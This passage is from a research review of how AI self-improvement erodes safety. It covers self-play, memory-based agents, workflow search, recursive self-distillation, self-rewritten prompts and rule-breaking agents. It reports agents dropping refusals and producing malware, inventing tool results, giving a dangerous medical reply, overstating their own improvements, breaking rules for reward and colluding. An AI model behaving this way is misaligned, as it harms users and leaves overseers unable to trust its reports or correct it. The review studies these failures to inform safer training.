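Shao and colleagues suggest that "optimization pressure" is a main cause, but they did not isolate it, since they did not vary how hard or how long they trained with each method. Their experiment does show that how a model learns from harmless problems matters a good deal, which is consistent with RLVR's better record in ordinary fine-tuning. On-policy data may again explain the difference, because the SFT copy learned from answers by later versions of the model, which had already changed. They ran each method only once, so chance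 may account for part of the gap.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter base model after self-play, using 1,000 pairs from an existing safety data set. The model's HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it had before self-play.

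They describe this repair as only partial, but the remaining gap is five answers out of 400, too few to distinguish a partial repair from a complete one. For a loop, it matters more whether the repair would survive further self-play, and whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests or solve fewer problems. They report no tests of these. The repair also depends on preference data from outside the loop, which self-play is meant to make unnecessary.

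### What was there to lose?

The four Absolute Zero models started from base or coding models that had not been through the usual instruction tuning. These starting models already gave harmful answers to 30% to 36% of plain requests on HarmBench. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well deliberately trained refusals survive.

Drops in the safe rate may also overstate the loss of caution, because the rate counts any harmless answer as safe, including a confused or useless one. A base model can score as safe because it fails to produce what the user asked for. Training that makes it better at working through a problem would then lower its score even if it refused just as often. The malware results are better evidence because they count explicit refusals. The coding models at first refused almost a third of the malware requests, and self-play removed nearly all of those refusals.

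Instruction-tuned models start out safer, and they seem to lose more of that safety during self-play. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) found that such models fell from refusing 96–99% of harmful requests to about 70–75% after 500 steps of the same self-play algorithm. AgentGen's decline also began from an instruction-tuned model. Self-training can therefore erode safety even in models that had already been made safe.

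### Learning through memory

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. It keeps notes on past tasks, and the software adds the relevant notes to the prompt for a new task.

Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct. The agent worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. On the 160 malware requests, its refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and its ASR rose from 0.6% to 20.6% (33 requests). Its other 40 answers after the three rounds were neither refusals nor successes.

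This is a much larger fall in refusals than most weight-training experiments report, but the notes may not have caused all of it. The prompt before the three rounds described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the later prompt also encouraged it to use the strategies and memories to complete the current task. Without a test of that encouragement alone, we cannot separate its effect from that of the notes. Wording clearly matters, because when Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as reference only and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9% and the ASR fell to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

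Memory can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In another experiment, seven leading models played sales, service, medical or financial advisers in 40 cases, with and without records of which past actions had pleased users. None of them behaved unsafely without the records, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat the records only as a reference reduced this to 51.4%. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest and deep breathing, because its records gave emergency referrals a 1% success rate. Shao and colleagues wrote these records by hand and made them extreme, so the experiment shows how models respond to biased memories but not how often agents would acquire them.

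A second version let the memories build up naturally. A customer-service agent dealt with 100 rounds of simulated customers and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with success. The test was small, with only ten queries, but the sudden change matters for monitoring. A single new memory could change how the agent handled later customers, so earlier good scores would not have predicted the collapse.

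Shao and colleagues also found smaller signs of dishonesty. They gave agents 30 tasks with tools that did not work and counted how often the agents invented a result. When the agents had stored plans from earlier tasks, the rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder and from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1, an increase of only three tasks for each model.

### Changes to workflow and tools

An agent's workflow, the sequence of calls it makes to its model, can change in a similar way. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve a coding workflow for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct over 20 iterations. The best version had the model write three separate solutions and then choose one. Accuracy on programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

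A simple calculation suggests why this harmless-looking workflow might be dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing and the model always chose a solution over a refusal, only 4.8% of requests (0.363³) would end in refusal. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. In one example Shao and colleagues examined, the model also chose the most complete malware of the three. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step lowered the ASR only to 77.5%.

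Their experiments on tools showed poor security. Across eight models, agents created and reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases. When six models had to package software projects containing hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. These results have no earlier score to compare with, so they do not measure erosion.

### Why harmless experience makes an agent less safe

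*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied memory more systematically. Seven models with fixed weights gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. One system prepared its memory in advance, while another added to it after every task. For each new task, the software normally retrieved the three most relevant items from memory.

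With the prepared memory, the attack success rate rose for every model on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the retrieved notes with extra general instructions of the same average length. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on BrowserART for the system that kept adding to its memory.

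| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must cause most of the increase. The SE-Agent experiment lacks this control.

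Zhao, Zhang and colleagues blame what they call execution-oriented experience. Notes from completed harmless tasks cover how to get things done but rarely when to stop. In one case, an agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It used a note from earlier tasks, about finding and activating key components such as lighting, to justify lighting the candle before putting it away.

Annotators examined the cases in which experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one and attributed most of these cases to notes of this kind. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its plan correctly. The agent had seemed safe in those cases because it could not complete the task, so the increase in ASR overstates the loss of caution. On BrowserART, formatting accounted for at most 17% of cases for any model.

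Two further results support their explanation. Retrieving more notes at once made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added notes from harmful tasks, notes of carrying out the tasks raised the ASR further, while notes of refusing them kept it down. The agents seem to repeat the kind of behaviour their notes describe. Refusal notes also made agents complete fewer harmless tasks, which suggests over-refusal.

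Shao and colleagues explain this slightly differently, arguing that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it. The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns what the notes contain and the second how much weight the model gives them. But SE-Agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 points, and telling it to treat memories only as a reference recovered just 12.5 of them, so a reminder to think independently is a weak remedy.

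### How the loss develops over hundreds of tasks

In the household tests, the ASR rose sharply at first, then levelled off without returning to its starting point. The longest run that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report used one model, Qwen3-32B, and lasted more than 800 steps on harmless web tasks. The model's ASR on 657 web safety tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This increase lasted but was small, far short of the collapse that steady compounding would produce over 800 rounds.

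A likely reason is that the agent reads only a few notes at a time. Its memory can keep growing, but the amount of experience in any one prompt does not. Changes to weights have no such limit, because each update builds on all the earlier ones. The contrast with SE-Agent's large loss after three rounds is harder to interpret because SE-Agent started with almost perfect refusals, while Qwen3-32B was already failing more than half of its tests. SE-Agent's notes and the harmful requests were also both about writing code.

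### Why protecting the weights cannot undo a change in memory

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write an agent's answer y to a request x as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the model with weights θ, and M(x) is the set of notes that the software retrieves for that request. Learning through memory changes M and leaves θ exactly as it was.

Most methods for preserving safety during training act on the model's weights, so they don't help when an agent changes only through the notes it keeps. Weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier behaviour, but the penalty is zero if no weight changes. Checkpoint averaging combines the current weights with an earlier set, which in this case is identical. Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into new training, and this agent isn't being trained. Even the KL divergence between the current model and the original would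 be zero if both received the same prompt. The change appears only when we compare the model's answers with and without its notes.

Developers could still train a model beforehand to resist misleading memories, as Shao and colleagues propose. Once an agent is in use, though, any correction has to act on what it stores, retrieves or reads. One advantage over repairing weights is that deleting the harmful notes removes their influence completely, unless the agent has trained on its own answers in the meantime, which may have carried that influence into its weights.

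## Recursive self-distillation: safe answers in, unsafe model out

An agent's notes affect its behaviour only while they are in its prompt, but self-distillation can train the influence of such extra text into the model's weights. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how a model's refusals change when it repeatedly distils itself using harmless extra text. Models that at first refused dangerous requests ended up fulfilling almost all of them, although training had started from their own safe answers. The researchers call this progressive misalignment.

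### The two losses

The student sees only a prompt x, while the teacher also sees some extra text f, such as a cue or a user's feedback. In the on-policy version the student writes an answer y, and training minimises

L_on = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ sg[π(· | x, f, y<t)] ) ]

In the off-policy version the teacher writes the answer, and training minimises

L_off = E[ Σₜ KL( sg[π(· | x, f, y<t)] ‖ π(· | x, y<t) ) ]

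π(· | x, y<t) gives the student's probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the answer before position t. The teacher's term is the same with f added. The KL divergence measures the gap between the two distributions at position t, the sum covers every position in the answer, and E averages over sampled answers. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during an update. Without it, the model could close the gap by learning to ignore f.

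The losses also compare the teacher's and student's distributions in opposite orders, and the off-policy order penalises the student more for giving low probability to an opening that the teacher uses.

After each update, the new weights are used for both the student and the teacher. Every update that moves the student towards the teacher also changes the teacher, so the student never reaches a fixed target.

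### Twenty prompts and a harmless cue

The main experiments used Phi-4 and Qwen3, two open-weight models with 14 billion parameters each. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the training set of just 20 harmful prompts on subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. At first, Qwen3 refused 19 of them outright, while Phi-4 more often offered help with something safer, such as protecting one's own accounts.

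Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two harmless cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", and a third, "Do not help with my request", as a control. When they added either harmless cue to the prompts of the untrained models, compliance with harmful requests stayed the same or fell. Each update used a single prompt, so one epoch amounted to 20 very small self-training rounds.

Training with the "Excellent" cue and the off-policy loss raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Phi-4 fulfilled from 26% to 94% in 80 updates, and Qwen3's share from 31% to 97% in 120. The "I like Owls" cue raised Phi-4's share to 89%, while the control cue lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged. None of the test questions appeared in the training set, so the damage had spread well beyond the 20 training prompts. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who tracked only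 those scores would have missed the damage.

On-policy training did less harm. Compliance reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The training settings may explain part of this difference, because the on-policy runs used 20% to 30% of the off-policy step size, though they continued for up to 1,000 updates.

All these figures are close to worst cases, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the models at every epoch on 151 validation questions and reported results from the epoch with the highest combined misalignment score. A developer who stopped at another epoch would probably see less damage. Choosing the worst epoch can exaggerate an effect, but it could not turn a stable rate of 30% into one above 90%.

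Further runs link the damage to recursion. When the researchers fine-tuned the original models on the teacher's first 20 answers, compliance fell slightly. When they kept the off-policy loss but froze the teacher at its original weights, compliance did not rise either. But the frozen-teacher runs reused the same 20 answers, while the recursive runs generated new ones each time. The comparison shows that the full loop matters, but it does not separate the effect of updating the teacher from the effect of changing the data.

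### Feedback from users

A fixed cue is artificial, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had a second model, Qwen3 8B, play a friendly user who was either an engaged learner or someone who valued practical usefulness. Both users had instructions to accept refusals and ask for nothing more. They praised the answer in the on-policy runs and stated a style preference before the answer in the off-policy runs. Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

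Feedback from these users was less neutral than "Excellent". The practical user liked clear, easy-to-follow explanations, which refusals seldom provide. The on-policy users had to be positive about every answer, so they would also have praised unsafe answers once those began to appear. The result is no less relevant, since many real users are pleasant and want useful answers.

The design follows Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, who proposed this kind of training as a way to improve models after release. Their method takes a user's next message o and asks the current model how likely each token of its earlier answer would have been had it known that message:

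A(yᵢ) = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y<i) / π(yᵢ | x, y<i) ]

Training makes a token more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. If a user asks for a plain yes or no and then complains about a longer reply, the extra words get negative values of A.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. Its scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests of chat quality, instruction following, difficult prompts, creative writing and knowledge. None of the tests measures refusals. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models, so changes in Qwen3-8B could not affect its later training data. In a separate online run of 1,500 interactions, the model learned three compatible preferences one after another from a simulated user and kept the earlier ones.

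They also found that follow-ups unrelated to the answer, such as a sum after a request for an email, give values of A close to zero. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the owl result suggests otherwise, since a remark unrelated to the request was enough to undo most refusals. Both findings could hold if values close to zero still push the model slightly but consistently in one direction. That push could add up over hundreds of updates, and the heatmaps that Kleine Buening and colleagues inspected show the signal only for single answers. They warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour and that their method cannot tell benign signals from adversarial ones. In the experiments with simulated users, however, refusals disappeared without anyone trying to steer the model.

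### Does the training need harmful prompts?

The main runs trained on harmful prompts. A loop that practises mathematics or code would not normally contain such prompts, while one that learns from its users would contain some among many ordinary requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore replaced some of the 20 prompts with randomly chosen harmless ones. The table shows the resulting compliance on SORRY-Bench with "Excellent" as the cue.

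| Model and loss | Before | 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 10 and 10 | 5 harmful, 15 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, off-policy | 31.1% | 88.3% | 83.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, on-policy | 31.1% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
| Phi-4 14B, off-policy | 26.1% | 99.3% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| Phi-4 14B, on-policy | 26.1% | 79.3% | 98.3% | 74.9% |

Dilution helped Qwen3 but not Phi-4, whose on-policy results here are all worse than with harmful prompts alone. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may partly explain the results. Settings also matter. The run that reached 98.3% used five times the step size of Phi-4's original on-policy run, which suggests that on-policy training is not inherently mild.

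In preliminary tests, the researchers saw no misalignment after training on random harmless prompts alone. They then searched for harmless prompts that would weaken refusals, and found them. Training on these alone raised on-policy compliance to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4, and off-policy compliance to 83% and 70%. Harmful prompts are therefore not necessary to cause this damage, but because these prompts were chosen to weaken refusals, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary data set would do so by accident.

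The same models look less unsafe on StrongREJECT, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is. The off-policy Qwen3 model fulfilled 83% of SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, and the on-policy model's StrongREJECT score showed no statistically significant increase. Many of the new answers must have complied without giving much usable detail.

The same search could work as a filter that keeps only the prompts with the lowest predicted risk. This worked for Qwen3, whose compliance fell to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy after 200 updates, but Phi-4's compliance rose to 55% and 47%. Phi-4's increase is hard to reconcile with the finding that random harmless prompts are safe, unless the preliminary tests were too short or risk scores computed at the start become inaccurate as the model changes.

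### Larger models

With "Excellent" and the off-policy loss, the increase in compliance grew with model size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT.

Small models already comply more often, which leaves less room for an increase, and the largest models ended near the top of SORRY-Bench's scale. Qwen3 14B had risen by 66 points in the main experiment, so that benchmark could hardly show a further rise at 32 billion parameters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer another reason for the trend. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the same cue creates a larger difference between teacher and student, and the student has more to learn from it. If they are right, self-distillation becomes riskier as models respond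 more strongly to their prompts, which is also what makes it useful.

### How a small shift could grow

The researchers measured the KL divergence between the Qwen3 model and its original version at each token position. The divergence grew from epoch to epoch and was concentrated in the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. They propose that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of these tokens and that recursion amplifies the shift.

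A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that the model opens with a refusal, with log-odds log[p / (1 − p)]. Suppose p starts at 0.98 and the cue lowers the teacher's log-odds by 0.3. In each round, the student matches the teacher completely and then becomes the new teacher.

| Rounds | Log-odds | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | 98% |
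| 1 | 3.59 | 97% |
| 5 | 2.39 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 13 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 20 | −2.11 | 11% |

The push is the same in every round, but the loss accelerates. The drop is less than one percentage point in the first round and more than seven in the thirteenth.

The calculation also suggests why a frozen teacher did no harm. Its log-odds would stay at 3.59, and the student would stop there, still refusing 97% of the time. Developers often use a middle option, a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. If the average takes in 2% of the student's log-odds per round, the teacher's log-odds fall by only 0.006 each round. In this example, the student's refusal rate still drops to 50%, but after about 600 rounds instead of 13.

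*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes the general problem in a theorem about training with a moving teacher. The change in the true training error from one step to the next is

L(θₖ₊₁) − L(θₖ) = Δ_S + Δ_T

where Δ_S is the student's progress towards the current teacher, which is never positive, and Δ_T is the effect of the teacher's own movement, which can have either sign. When Δ_T is positive and larger than the student's progress, the model gets worse by its own objective although each individual step was correct.

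The toy calculation does not explain why the drift should run towards compliance. It assumes that the cue makes refusals a little less likely, yet adding the cue to the original models' prompts had the opposite effect or none. Praise may move some probability from stock refusals to other openings that are equally safe at first but later lead to unsafe text more easily, which would fit the researchers' explanation of the control cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present amplification as a hypothesis and do not claim to know which cues trigger it. A teacher with a suitable cue can also make models safer. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this by giving a frozen teacher a safety-related context, and the effect again came mostly through the early tokens that determine whether the model complies.

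Training on good answers has also produced a worse model in mathematics, where the effect is better understood. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems with the full solution in its prompt. On a sample of 100 problems, this cut words such as "wait" and "perhaps" from about 183 per answer to about 9. When they fine-tuned the model on 800 of these confident, correct answers, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct answers written without the solution, it scored 51.0%. The first set had taught the model a confident style that only makes sense when the solution is already known. A filter that checked each answer for correctness or safety would have passed every answer in that set.

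### When the output breaks down

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued recursive self-distillation long enough, the models stopped making sense, for example by echoing the cue. The dangerous stage comes earlier, while the models still write fluently.

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, studied breakdown in Qwen3-8B as it learned chemistry by on-policy self-distillation. When they copied the student into the teacher after every step, answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and the run soon had to end. Of all the schedules, copying every 50 steps gave the highest accuracy after 100 steps, at 75.5%. In a longer run on that schedule, accuracy fell to zero at step 189, which they attribute to copying the student while it was temporarily drifting. Their own method copies the student only after a minimum wait, and only if its reward has improved and the length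 of its answers has not become erratic. It copied three times in 300 steps and finished at 80.6%. The method does not check safety before copying, so a student that had improved at chemistry but lost its refusals could still become the next teacher.

Other forms of self-training end in similar ways. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that after 100 training steps, small Qwen3 models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave repetitive answers that never finished. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) tested full rounds of self-training, retraining code models on their own programs. SantaCoder, a small code model, fell below its starting score over 5 to 20 rounds with each of six filters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that performance on rare material tends to decline early and that collapse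 comes sooner when a larger share of the text is model-written. These studies measured skills, not safety, but refusals would also be rare material in a loop that writes only mathematics or code.

### Self-distillation as a remedy for forgetting

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) view the same technique much more favourably in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their teacher model receives an expert's worked answer to each question, and the student trains on its own attempts, learning to predict what the teacher would write. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical reasoning, then used six general tests to measure how well it kept its earlier skills. It had averaged 65.5% on those tests before training.

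| New skill | Before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Earlier skills after SFT | Earlier skills after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than SFT did and lowered the average score on other tasks by at most one point. But instruction following fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after training on chemistry. When one model learned all three skills in turn through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with SFT lost each skill as soon as training moved to the next.

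None of the six tests measures refusals, so these results do not contradict progressive misalignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found that general abilities survived. In both studies, the riskiest arrangement was to use the current student as its own teacher. When Shenfeld and colleagues did this, small fluctuations grew through the feedback loop and training diverged. A frozen teacher was stable but taught less, so they settled on a slow running average. The main experiments on progressive misalignment used the current student as the teacher.

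They also noticed that the student's answers sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text...", copied from a teacher that had been given a text the student never saw. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed these phrases without lowering accuracy. Refusals also depend on those first tokens, so this measure might protect them too, but Shenfeld and colleagues used it only to remove the phrases.

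Evidence that self-distillation protects even ordinary skills is mixed. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation from feedback to teach a model mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, accuracy in mathematics reached 56.4% but fell to 34.4% by the end, and tool use finished at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A teacher updated with 5% of the student's weights at each step collapsed after the third task. The model learned more slowly with GRPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but finished above the original model in every category.

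In their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) suggest that the method causes less forgetting than SFT but more than reinforcement learning, because it corrects every token instead of giving one reward per answer. They add that Wang and colleagues tested an algorithm whose developers had measured less forgetting with it than with GRPO, and they consider the disagreement unresolved.

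The most important case for self-improvement lies between these experiments. A loop built to gain skills would probably give its teacher useful information, move it slowly and train mostly on harmless tasks, as Sick and colleagues' loop does. Each of those choices could protect refusals or only postpone their loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open question whether safety would erode in a model that repeatedly distils itself on coding tasks chosen to improve its programming.

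## Honesty and rule-following across rounds

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns refusals. Researchers know much less about whether a model stays truthful, follows its rules and judges its own work accurately over repeated rounds. The studies that come closest to testing this differ in whether they carry over a set of instructions, a record of past rewards or the model's weights from one round to the next.

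### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before every conversation. The models, whose weights stayed fixed, were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro.

Each run began with an empty prompt. In every iteration the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. The task in each run was to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever the model liked. Each model had three runs per task, for a total of 54. Runs could last up to 20 iterations, though Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, after about three iterations on average.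 GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs.

The prompts expressed fairly stable values. Stroganov used a language model to classify the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. A keyword search of the 134 prompts from the free-choice runs found no language of domination, deception or power-seeking. The values were less stable between the first and last prompts. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped words that an earlier prompt had used for at least one of four values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). One Claude Sonnet run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

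This is weak evidence that self-modification preserves honesty. The same unchanged model wrote every prompt in a run, so the recurring values are unsurprising. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The wording of the prompts therefore seems to reflect the model's original training. The study also didn't run a standard honesty or safety test on early and late prompts, so a model could have kept the word "honesty" while becoming less honest.

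GPT-4o's notes show how much a model's description of its changes can differ from the changes themselves. When it adopted its fiftieth prompt, it described the change as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward.

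### Did the changes improve anything?

Stroganov checked a sample of the changes from the runs in which the task was to become better. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. A judge then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It saw each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer both times. The judge was the same model running the old prompt. Gemini was no longer available for this check.

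| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, which ranged from its first change to its ninety-sixth, its choice as judge flipped with the order of the answers. Either the changes made no difference or GPT-4o is a poor judge that mostly responds to position. The design cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes no pair of answers known to differ in quality. Either would be a problem for a loop that relies on the model's own judgement.

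GPT-5.1's eight-to-three result may be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the old and new prompts were equally good. However, the judge's complaints were consistent, and it often found the newer answers wordier and less concrete. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Of the six comparisons of their later changes, two showed improvement, two showed decline and two showed no difference. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped to write the paper, but the counts come from recorded outputs that anyone can check.

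### Why mistaken self-assessment matters in a loop

A loop improves a model only if it keeps good changes and rejects bad ones. GPT-4o adopted 96% of its drafts, so its loop filtered out almost nothing, while Claude Opus rejected 72%. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and found no mention of the possibility that an apparent improvement was due to chance, though each model relied on a single conversation per test. Under those conditions, a loop could adopt a small loss of honesty as easily as a gain, and later rounds would build on that loss.

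*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, even with consistent scoring, a sequence of updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls in every round. In its example, a benchmark has a time limit, and a program can eventually solve ten tasks but only two of them within the limit. Each update makes one slow task fast enough to count and makes another slow task unsolvable. After four updates, the measured score has risen from two to six, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from ten to six.

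The theorem shows that such sequences exist, but not that they are common. It assumes only that the test misses some of what matters, so it holds even without deception or an adversary. The paper recommends a small test in every round and a larger one from time to time, which would expose the decline. For honesty, the larger test would cover many more questions and situations than the routine one.

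### When breaking a rule pays

Stroganov's models set their own standard of success, whereas *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose surroundings reward them for breaking rules. It describes two mechanisms. In self-interested exploration, an agent breaks a rule, earns more and repeats the behaviour. In imitative strategy diffusion, agents see others profit from breaking a rule and copy them. In both cases, the software adds past choices and rewards to the next prompt without changing the weights, much as in the memory-driven shortcuts described earlier.

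Han and colleagues' main test of the first mechanism used 16 invented situations. In one, a baker has orders to buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 prompts for six rounds. They also trained versions of each model to follow such rules, using either preference pairs (DPO) or reinforcement learning (GRPO). The table shows the share of choices that broke the rule.

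| Model | Rule training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.2% | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 29.7% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 23.4% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 50.0% | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 18.8% | 35.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 7.8% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

Rule-following fell quickly. In four of the six rows, more than half of the total rise in violations came in the second round, after the agent had seen the result of only one choice. Violations rose by 12 to 27 percentage points in the trained models, about as much as in the untrained ones, so training lowered the initial violation rate but did not clearly slow its rise.

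Han and colleagues conclude that aligned models converge towards unaligned behaviour, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Every trained model still broke fewer rules in round six than its untrained counterpart, and for Llama with GRPO the gap had grown from 42 points to 53. The reward also favoured breaking the rule throughout, so the experiment shows how rule-following changes when violations are rewarded, but not whether repetition alone weakens it.

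A second test gave Qwen3-8B easy mathematics problems, which it could solve without help, and then hard ones on which a coding tool was useful but cost more. After one easy problem, the agents used the tool 8% of the time, and after four they almost never used it. Accuracy on the hard problems fell from 33% to 21% for the original model and from 83% to 54% for the GRPO version. Han and colleagues attribute the drop both to agents abandoning the tool and to habits learned on the easy problems.

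This is a weak test of alignment, because avoiding the tool can be what the instructions ask for. In the February 2026 revision by Han and colleagues, the prompt tells the agent to maximise its reward. A correct answer earns 1.2, using the tool costs 0.7 and reasoning without it costs 0.2. The tool is worth using only if

1.2 p(tool) − 0.7 > 1.2 p(no tool) − 0.2

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The tool must therefore raise that chance by more than 42 percentage points. The prompt also recommends the tool for complex problems, so its two pieces of advice can conflict.

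### How rule-breaking spreads between agents

Han and colleagues studied imitation with a game in which eight agents could each choose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, all of them gained. If too few did, only the colluders lost. In one game that needed four colluders, agents trained against collusion were cautious at first, but five still colluded in the first round. After seeing that collusion had succeeded, seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third. When early attempts failed, collusion often fell to almost nothing, so the first round largely determined the outcome.

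In the example prompt, colluding means putting money into a shared pool that raises everyone's capital by 20%. This harms no outsider, and the prompt contains no rule against investing. The game shows that agents copy a profitable choice even after training against it, but it provides little evidence about whether they would copy a harmful one.

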